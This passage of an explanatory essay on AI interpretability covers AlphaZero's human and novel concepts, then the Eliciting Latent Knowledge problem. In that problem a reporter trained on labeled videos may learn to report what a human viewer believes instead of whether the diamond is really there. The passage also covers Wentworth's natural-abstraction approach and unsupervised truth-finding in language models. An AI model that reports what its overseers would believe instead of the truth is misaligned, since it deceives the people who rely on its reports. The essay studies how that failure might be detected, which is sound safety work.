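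This is some of the best evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts on its own, though chess makes doing so easier than most domains do. People invented the rules, and concepts such as check follow directly from them. People and AlphaZero had the same goal, and both kept whatever helped them win. A weighted sum can also recover information that a network doesn't use, although the second experiment makes this less of a concern for material.

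AlphaZero had also developed concepts that people lacked. Schut and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) found them by comparing the moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with the ones it rejected, looking for directions in the network's activations along which the preferred lines of play had consistently higher values. To select new concepts, they kept the directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

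The concepts had no names, so the grandmasters who learned them had to infer them from examples. A capable learner can share many of our concepts and still base some of its decisions on other concepts. A search for only human concepts would miss these, even if it reliably found material and king safety.

### Picking out the intended concept

Even if a machine has the concept a person wants, it may also have others that fit the same examples. The best-known statement of this problem is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with automated defenses. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner chooses actions meant to keep the diamond safe. But a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and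 the predicted video would still look fine.

The network's internal numbers may encode that the diamond is gone. To find out, people could train a second program, called a reporter, to read those numbers and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where they can tell the answer from the video. At least two different reporters would answer those cases correctly. One reports whether the diamond is there, and the other reports whether a person watching the video would think it is.

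| Situation | Reporter that tracks the diamond | Reporter that tracks a viewer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

More examples of the first two kinds can't distinguish the reporters, and labeling mistakes favor the wrong one. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a trick fools them in 20. The reporter that tracks the diamond matches 99.8 percent of the labels, while the one that tracks what people believe matches all of them.

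Christiano and colleagues considered giving labelers better tools, so that fewer tricks would fool them. This helps, but a reporter could then learn to predict what a well-equipped person would believe, which differs from the truth whenever a trick fools that person too. They also considered penalizing complicated reporters. Whether this works depends on how the network represents the world. A truthful reporter can be very simple if the network has a variable for the diamond, but if the network's concepts are unlike ours, translating them could be harder than predicting what a person would think.

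The natural abstraction hypothesis would make the first case more likely, and Wentworth proposed using it in *What Does The Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK* (2022). A real diamond looks much the same from one video frame to the next, so many frames share information about its appearance. Suppose the diamond has a tiny flaw. If the network predicts that the flaw will appear in earlier frames but not in later ones, it must be representing the later "diamond" as something else.

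Wentworth acknowledges that this only works if the picture is an imperfect copy. An efficient network might also never calculate what is happening behind the picture, since it only has to predict the video. Then the network would contain no answer to read, though we might still be able to work one out from what it has learned about how objects move. His method would also produce a single summary that mixed the diamond with the wall and the lighting, and in 2022 he did not yet know how to separate them.

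What people believe may also be a natural concept. Beliefs affect what people say and do in many situations, so representing them would help a network predict human behavior. Showing that a concept is natural would then not be enough to tell whether it is truth or human belief.

A similar confusion arose with language models. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched for truth without labels by looking for a direction in a model's internal numbers that gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, as truth should. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other properties reverse in the same way. When they added a character's opinion to the text of movie reviews, the search could find that opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Labels for reviews where the character was wrong would have separated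 the two, but only because the researchers already knew the right answers.
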